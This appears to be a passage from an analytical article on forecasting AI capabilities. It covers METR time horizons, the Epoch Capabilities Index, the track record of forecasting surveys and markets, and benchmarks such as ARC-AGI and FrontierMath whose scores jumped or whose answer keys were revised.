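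The measurement is also very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6. That interval rules out the forecast of 3.2 hours but not the forecasts of 6.2 or 15. It covers about three and a half doublings, or ten months of progress even at the fastest rate. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another LessWrong post, argues that METR's results therefore show a trend over several years but not over a few months. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better.

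The measured trend also depends on METR's analysis choices. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the mistake had raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, making the trend look too steep. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the 89-day doubling time predates it and was probably a little too short. If the correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by the full 20%, the old procedure would have given 15 hours, as the 89-day trend predicted.

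The shape of the curve can make a better model look worse. Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which kept the predicted success rate above 50% for longer tasks. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% sooner. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

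The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes, which is closer to the forecast from the 131-day doubling time than to the one from the 89-day time. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks. Almost all of the difference came from a few research tasks on which the model did unusually well.

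METR's data strongly suggest that the horizon has grown faster than the original trend since 2024, but they aren't enough to determine how much faster, or what happened over the summer of 2026. Metavert reports that the last update listed on METR's page is dated 8 May, and METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that METR measures some models late and skips others because its capacity is limited.

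### Does the choice of scale decide the answer?

The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, while METR's time horizon has shot upwards. Yet they describe much the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that they could convert one kind of measure into the other fairly well:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Equal increases in C multiply the time horizon by the same factor, so progress can look steady or explosive depending on which of the two is plotted.

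For example, the horizon was 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. It grew by nearly twice as many hours in the ten weeks between the last two models as in the nine months before, but by only a little over half as many doublings.

Taking logarithms doesn't solve the problem, because the ECI's units also depend on an assumption. Ho and colleagues assume that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-shaped curve. If the upper part of the capability scale were stretched, the lower part squeezed, and all the curves adjusted to match, the predicted benchmark scores would be exactly the same, but the straight line would bend upwards. So benchmark scores can't be used to tell which version measures capability correctly. The claim that progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024 is therefore true only on some scales.

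A comment on the LessWrong post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is much more likely to show this than the logarithm of the time horizon, because the ECI uses more data of more kinds. More varied data make the index less dependent on any one set of tasks, but they can't show that a rise from 130 to 140 is as large a gain in capability as a rise from 150 to 160.

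People can check a forecast of the ECI whatever units the index uses, because the forecast implies a score on each benchmark in the index. The scale matters for forecasting only because extending a straight line gives different forecasts on different scales. Choosing a scale therefore means choosing a forecasting rule, which forecasters can test against later results.

METR's data provide an easy test of this kind. A straight line through only the time horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 predicts 6 hours for February 2026 and 10 hours for November 2026 if it is drawn in hours, or 7.5 hours and 41 hours if it is drawn in the logarithm of hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, more than the line in hours predicted for November. This favours the logarithmic scale, but one measurement with such a wide interval is weak evidence. The ECI's scale has more support, because a straight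 line on it closely predicted five successive records.

A forecast that succeeds over one year may still fail over five, because a slightly wrong scale causes little error at first and much more later. Ho and colleagues' conversion formula shows how quickly the uncertainty can grow, even if both the straight line and the formula are right. If capability rises by 0.45 units a year, the lower end of their interval, the time horizon grows about 5-fold in one year and 150-fold in three. At 0.67 units a year, the upper end, it grows about 12-fold in one year and 1,700-fold in three.

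Changes in the benchmarks themselves are a harder problem. Ho and colleagues say their collection is probably biased towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. If benchmark makers turn to other kinds of work, the trend in the index could change even if developers keep improving their models in the same way.

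## Forecasts recorded in advance and how they turned out

Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores and later compared them with the results. These forecasts are better evidence than back-tests, but there are few of them. Most of the forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were too low, some by a huge margin, while the forecasts for 2025 were much closer.

### The first contest

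Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned the earliest of these forecasts in 2021, and reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. This is how they did on the first date:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
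|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the errors in the four forecasts independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time. Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval forecasters could enter, which might explain the miss on MMLU but hardly explains the one on MATH.

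The forecasters expected the top MATH score to be 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Google's Minerva model almost reached the 2025 figure three years early, in a result published on the day the 2022 forecast fell due. The record until then had been about 7%, so a day earlier the 2022 forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the next year's forecast was even further off, since the record in June 2023 was 69.6%.

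In July 2022, Steinhardt recorded forecasts for June 2023, giving a probability to every range of scores. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to that score or a lower one. The MMLU result, 86.4%, fell at the 66th. Forecasters on the website Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again did badly on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5% that summer. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that just combining two existing methods should give 74.2%.

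For MATH, he had listed possible improvements and estimated how much each would add. He found a gain of 14 points easy to imagine, and the actual gain was about 18. He later guessed that training on worked solutions added 8 points, a larger model added 5, a better balance between model size and training text added 4, and more text added 2, while less specialized training in mathematics took away 1. He had forgotten about the extra text and hadn't considered that anything might get worse. His total was close despite these errors, as we would expect if progress comes from many small improvements, but with only two results this could also be luck.

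One participant said in the comments that he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months. Outsiders who forecast next year's scores are sometimes guessing at results that people inside a company already know.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger exercise in 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and the others "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what then happened in AI:

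| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Progress beat expectations on all four questions, and the superforecasters gave these outcomes a probability of less than 10% on average. A single outcome with a probability of 9% would be less surprising. But the four errors probably have a common cause, so they are closer to one big mistake about the pace of AI than to four separate ones.

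Steinhardt identified part of that mistake. In the first round, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 at only 55%, although Minerva had reached 50% at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts in the final round. The experts may have done better at first simply because they had heard about Minerva.

The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of more than 30.

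### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. There were 421 respondents. In the middle of the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which changed two of the starting scores:

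| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

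On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 30 points, even with o3's scores as the starting point.

The SWE-Bench Verified forecast was 7 points too high and the OSWorld forecast almost 13 points too low, but the two errors are similar in size on the logit scale, at a little over half a logit each. The Cybench error is about one logit, nearly twice as large as either.

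The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by coincidence. People who answered before o3 gave a median that o3 had already passed by the end of 2024, while people who answered afterwards tended to guess somewhat too high. The combined median was close to the result because these errors offset each other. The starting score of 24% also wasn't comparable with the final score, because OpenAI measured the first and Epoch AI measured the second. Epoch AI's own measurements of o3 were at most about 19%.

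The OSWorld result is also less clear than it looks, because the benchmark's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The forecasters were predicting scores on a somewhat different test from the one the models took.

### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

One cause of the error was an outdated starting score. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

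Epoch AI read the explanations from a few dozen respondents and suggested two other causes. Some respondents said the tasks were hard without extrapolating the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This expectation was wrong, but it concerned what companies would publish rather than what models could do.

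On SWE-Bench Verified, by contrast, respondents argued that reasoning models suit coding, that companies train specifically for this benchmark, and that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly correct and finds it slightly puzzling that the score didn't end up nearer 90%, which suggests that good reasons for expecting fast progress aren't enough to predict the exact score.

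### Who the respondents were

The survey's organisers recruited respondents mostly through social media and AI Digest's newsletter. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence", machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

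These forecasters expected fast progress and were surveyed about a year when it happened, but their forecasts might have been far too high in a slow year. It's also hard to tell whether forecasters have improved since 2022 or whether more optimistic people answered this survey.

Survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, which is some evidence against the idea that optimism explains the result. But the difference was small enough to be chance, and the respondents who expected it later had also chosen to follow AI Digest, and most of them still expected such machines by 2040.

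Some respondents also gave an 80% interval for each answer. If these intervals were well judged, about 80% should contain the result:

| Question | Share of 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| AI companies' revenue | 58% |

These figures are less informative than they seem because each question has only one result. If Cybench scores had risen a little less, many of the intervals that missed would have contained the result. Still, the respondents don't appear to have been wildly overconfident about benchmarks.

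### Revenue and risk

They did much worse on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.)

The survey again gave respondents an outdated starting point, $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. Starting from $6.4 billion, that growth would have given about $22 billion, still well short of the result, because revenue grew almost fivefold. Revenue has no ceiling at 100%, as a benchmark score does, so underestimating its growth can produce a very large error.

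The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Three questions are a very small sample, and OpenAI rewrote its rating system during the year. That made the weapons question hard to settle, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave it unresolved.

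The respondents, who were more optimistic about AI than most people, underestimated the industry's revenue but overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, according to AI Futures Project. Its forecasts are for the end of the year, so there are no final results yet. But other forecasts for 2026 already look too low.

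The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same people about AI. Its members predicted scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median forecast for 2026 was 14%, and a model has already reached 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The panel disagreed widely, so some members were much closer than the median.

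LEAP also asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicts 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeds the public's forecast for December, and the experts' forecast is only 10% higher.

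The medians are close to what METR's original trend implies. If the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours in April and doubles every 207 days, it reaches 3.5 hours by the end of December. If it doubles every 131 days, METR's newer estimate for the 50% horizon since 2023, it reaches nearly 6 hours.

The experts' longer-range answer is harder to reconcile with either trend. The median expert expects a model to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 requires about one and a quarter doublings. At METR's original rate this would take less than nine months, but the experts allow at least three years. They may expect progress to slow sharply, doubt that METR will be able to measure such long horizons, or have answered the two questions without comparing them. Superforecasters said 2028, so they now expect faster progress than the experts do, the reverse of 2022.

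Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025, seems to have set her forecast for 2026 too low. Early in 2026, the long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of around 15. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she thought this was too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February.

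Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific feats and checked them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). One modest milestone was solving the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, after every model had failed the hardest one in 2025. Several AI systems got perfect scores. A more ambitious milestone was turning a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure that she considers as good as an admired existing game. No system had done this. Such forecasts cover abilities that benchmarks leave out, but judging whether they came true depends partly on her taste.

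Other forecasts have overestimated progress. Among those graded in *2025 in AI predictions*, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the post judges mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would that year solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but no model did. Both forecasts were about spectacular achievements, for which there was no series of past scores to extend.

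### How AI 2027 has fared

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems automate AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same authors, estimates that events have moved at about 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. If that continued, an event predicted for two years after publication would take between 27 and 34 months.

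That is a good result so far for such a bold scenario. But the result combines many different predictions into a single measure of pace, and the people who made the predictions also decided how to combine them. The scenario's most distinctive claim is that progress will accelerate, mostly in 2027. Its success so far is therefore better evidence that its authors extended current trends well than that progress will accelerate.

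One of its predictions scored badly, judging by the discussion under AI Futures Project's grading for 2025. This concerned uplift, meaning how much AI assistance speeds people up. Part of the problem was that the authors had overestimated uplift at the start. Even the current value is very uncertain:

| Evidence | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's study of programmers | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| A researcher's private estimate for AI research as a whole | 1.7 times |
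| A survey of Anthropic employees, April 2026 | 4 times |

METR believes its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimates a twofold speed-up for coding. These estimates vary so widely that a forecaster could predict almost anything from no effect to a fourfold speed-up and find some evidence of being right. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check because people can usually agree on what the score was.

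AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the estimate for AI that can automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo now assumes they double every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

But he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought was needed to automate coding, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. So someone who forecast the time horizon perfectly could still be wrong by half a year or more about when coding will be automated.

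### Dates for general AI

The disagreement is far greater about AI that can do everything people can. These are some of the median dates:

| Who answered | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| The same survey a year later | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
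| The same survey a year later | The same | 2116 |
| AI Digest respondents, 2024–25 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2030 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI | 2050 |

Sarma and colleagues point out that in the later AI Impacts survey, the median date for automating all labour is 69 years after the median date for machines doing every task better than people. Replacing workers takes longer than building machines that could replace them, but 69 years seems a long time when the machines are already better at everything. Rewording a question about the same event can also shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

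The wording of the question explains only part of the disagreement between forecasts. AI Digest's respondents and the researchers in AI Impacts' survey forecast almost the same event, but their medians differ by 17 years. Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training who work at the same organization and look at the same data often disagree about when AGI will arrive.

The dates are unstable too. On Metaculus, some forecasts of general AI went from about 50 years away to about five. Most estimates have moved closer, but individual forecasters sometimes move theirs further away. AI 2027's estimate for automated coding moved later, to late 2029, and then earlier again.

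People with good short-term forecasting records don't agree about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the questions that had resolved and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. AI Futures Project suggests that because AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2030, we are naively on track for 2030. This inference is weak, because respondents who expected it later predicted the benchmarks just as well. Epoch AI explains that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, because only one of them thinks high scores mean it is close.

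### Do people beat a trend line?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, raised the concern that its own respondents might forecast poorly, since a long-term study of political forecasting had found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. The paper expressed hope that AI experts might do better, because progress in many technologies has been regular and because many people's predictions can be averaged.

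In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median was probably a little more accurate than predicting no change, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

That result covers all 38 questions that had resolved, many of which had nothing to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute says that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works very badly for MATH scores, even though it works well for questions such as whether nuclear weapons will be used.

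For AI benchmarks, the most direct comparison is between AI Digest's survey and the statistical forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made a few weeks after it closed. The statistical forecasts were closer than the survey's median by one point on SWE-Bench Verified and by four on Cybench. People did much better on RE-Bench, where the statistical forecast was far too low. Many of those with the highest RE-Bench forecasts had argued that its tasks suit reasoning models and give quick feedback, which the statistical method couldn't take into account. But similar arguments about reasoning models led people to overestimate scores on SWE-Bench Verified.

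Forecasters also have to choose which trend to extend. For MATH in 2021, they had hardly any earlier scores to extend. For the time horizon in 2026, they had several trends to choose from, and using a doubling time of 131 days instead of 207 changed the forecast by more than the gap between LEAP's experts and the public. Cotra saw that the trend might have sped up and adjusted for it, but not by enough.

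## Benchmarks that jumped, filled up or were revised

Forecasters have been badly wrong about some benchmarks even while general measures stayed close to trend. The worst misses tend to involve benchmarks on which almost every model still scored near zero, because those scores contain little information about how fast models are improving.

### The floor problem

Suppose the best model solves 1% of the tasks on a new benchmark. In one possible world, models gain one logit a year on it, and in another they gain five:

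| | One logit a year | Five logits a year |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate a year ago | 0.4% | 0.007% |
| Chance of solving 0 of 100 tasks a year ago | 69% | 99% |
| Success rate today | 1% | 1% |
| Success rate in one year | 3% | 60% |
| Success rate in two years | 7% | over 99% |

In either world, a forecaster would probably have seen a score of 0 out of 100 last year and about 1 out of 100 this year, so that evidence fits a forecast of 3% as well as one of 60%.

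Even the 1% is uncertain, because a model that solves one task in 100 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, a range of more than five logits.

More attempts would help distinguish the slow world from the fast one. A year ago, 1,000 independent attempts would have produced about four successes in the slow world and probably none in the fast world. OpenAI measured low pass rates on HumanEval this way, but repeated attempts get expensive when the tasks are long. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of small video games, cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

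Forecasting benchmark scores from a general measure of capability requires an estimate of the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which would make the forecasts too late. If the estimate is 0.3 units too high and capability rises by 0.69 units a year, models will reach 50% on the benchmark about five months before the forecast date.

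The people who make hard benchmarks choose tasks that current models fail. A starting score near zero is partly a result of that choice, and it doesn't show that models are far from succeeding.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of how one grid of colored squares turns into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid.

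The first version had already surprised forecasters. The median forecast for Metaculus' question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* was July 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2025 to March 2028. The question resolved in December 2024, about a year and a half before the median date. Only four people had made forecasts, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

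The foundation behind the benchmark, ARC Prize (2025), released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. At least two people had solved every task within two attempts. Language models without extended reasoning scored 0%, and public reasoning models scored in single digits. Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| End of 2025 | Winner of ARC Prize's public contest | 24% |
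| End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| End of 2025 | Best system of any kind | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |

One trader called the last step "a massive jump" on *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events and the price serves as a probability. The step is less dramatic on the logit scale. The best score gained about 3.6 logits between May and the end of December, or nearly half a logit a month. Another six weeks at that rate would have taken it from 54% to about 71%, so extending the trend would have predicted a little over half of the gain.

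But nobody could have made that forecast in May 2025, when 3% was almost the only nonzero score available. The trend became visible only after scores had risen from near zero.

Forecasts made near the launch did reasonably well over short periods. The main question on Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark* was whether any AI system would reach 30% within three months, and none did. One trader wanted to bet that a system would, but only if the market first put the chance that none would at 90%.

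People also predicted the contest well. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's market *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?* gave the winning entry a 17% chance of reaching 50%. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, put the chance of a winning score between 20% and 30% at 54%, and the winner scored 24%.

The contest result was probably easier to predict because the winning system was cheap to run. ARC Prize reports that the winner cost $0.20 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $2.20. The best score at any cost is a different quantity to forecast, since a company can raise it by spending more on each puzzle.

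### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so the player has to work out what counts as winning. In its announcement, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The best AI score was about 0.5% after ARC Prize made the scoring slightly more generous in April.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, a gain of 5.8 logits in under six months. This was a faster rate than in the first table's fast world.

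Some forecasters anticipated a large gain. In June, traders in a Manifold market put the chance that a model would reach 50% at 52% before 2027 and 81% before July 2027. Their median date was therefore around the end of December, less than four months after a model actually did so. But by June the traders had already seen three months of results since the launch.

They were more doubtful about human-level performance. In May, traders on Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* put the chance at 16%, and one put it below 1%. Astra scored 99.9% in a different harness, so whether they were wrong depends on which of its scores counts.

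ARC Prize writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected even an AI system that could finish a game to need many more moves than a person. But in that second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

ARC Prize now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person. This may help explain why scores rose so quickly. If most of the games require a similar kind of understanding, they are about equally hard for a model, and scores follow a steep sigmoid.

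### FrontierMath and its answer key

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, and keeps all but two of them private. The best scores since then look like slow progress followed by an explosion:

| Date | Best model tested by Epoch AI | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% |
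| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6%, on a corrected set |

Forecasts for the first six months were good. Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* opened on launch day. In October 2025, traders gave a 50% chance that the best score at the end of the year would be between 10% and 20%. By 13 December they had raised this to 61%, and the top score on 21 December was 18.8%.

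Forecasts for 2026 were much too low. In February, the median forecast on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* was about 64% for the end of the year, with a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more. By May the median had risen to about 68%, but that chance was still 4%. Astra passed 90% four months later.

Forecasters had also erred in the other direction, by overestimating performance. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7% for the whole benchmark, while the result on the main set was 40.7%.

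Part of the 2026 error came from the benchmark itself. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

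So 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty. If models could never get credit for those 19, the highest possible score was 62%, and anyone who bet on 90% could win only if Epoch AI changed the test. The true ceiling was probably a little higher, because a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty problem.

A rough correction makes the jump much less surprising. Dividing each score by 0.62 gives the share of sound problems solved:

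| | Published score | Share of sound problems |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 6% | 10% |
| March 2026 | 38% | 60% |
| September 2026, by extending the logit trend | 76% | 92% |
| September 2026, actual | | 97.6% |

Extending the trend in the published scores gives 76%, which is above the old ceiling but far below the actual result. Extending the trend in the corrected scores gives 92%, or about 38 of the 41 private problems in the new set, and Astra solved 40.

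This calculation uses hindsight, since nobody had counted the faulty problems before the review. It also assumes that the faulty problems were otherwise no harder than the rest. But it suggests that much of the apparent sudden leap was fairly steady progress measured with a bad answer key.

The revision also changed what forecasters were predicting. Under Manifold's rules, an updated version from Epoch AI would count if it was of comparable difficulty, so traders needed to allow for corrections. Metaculus instead marks the Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* as annulled, quite possibly because the test had changed.

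In May, Manifold traders put the chance of a score of at least 80% by the end of the year at 16%. On 16 June, four days after the revision, traders in another Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, put it at 98.9%. New models also came out during those weeks, so the corrections don't account for all of the change. But Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings much the same.

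FrontierMath's Tier 4 is now nearly useless for measuring further progress. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in late September.

### Smaller changes to the test

Small changes matter more on a small benchmark. FrontierMath Tier 4 had 48 private problems, each worth about 2 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI found faults in two of them in January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro got credit for both after the fix. That was worth about 4 points, on a benchmark where the record a month earlier had been 19%.

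In November 2025, Epoch AI also gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because more and more models were running out. It reran only some recent, strong models, so the larger budget could explain part of any difference between them and older models.

Technical failures lowered some scores too. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 attempts never finished because of connection errors with Google's servers, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. Without those errors, the model's score of 19% could have been as high as 25%. Grok 4 scored 2% in a run with errors on eight problems.

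OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to some of the problems, so its models may have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it couldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what an unfair advantage would produce.

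Other benchmarks have needed repairs. According to a Manifold trader, ARC Prize updated 8 of the 120 public tasks in ARC-AGI-2 soon after its release. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists several benchmarks whose methods or contents changed or turned out to have problems, including SWE-bench, the software-bug benchmark.

A coding benchmark uses automatic tests to check whether a fix is right, and a faulty test can reject a correct fix. Suppose this happens on 10% of tasks and the best model scores 80%. If the model gains one logit, a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% will predict a score of 92%. With the true ceiling of 90%, the same gain gives 86%, and no model can reach 92%.

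### The index over the same months

The Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its trend of about 15 points a year while these benchmarks jumped:

| Benchmark | Period | Best score | Gain in logits | Rise in the ECI record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | End of 2025 to February 2026 | 54% to 84.6% | 1.5 | about 1 point |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | March to September 2026 | 38% to 97.6% | 4.2, partly from corrections | about 8 points |
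| ARC-AGI-3 | March to September 2026 | 0.5% to 62.7% | 5.8 | about 8 points |

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", while Astra's score on the index was within a point or two of the trend. The two findings are compatible because ARC-AGI-3 measures one kind of ability, and scores on it rose from the bottom to the middle of the range while scores on many other benchmarks were changing slowly.

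Some of the index's steadiness comes from averaging. In a plain average of 59 benchmarks, a 60-point jump on one raises the average by about a point.

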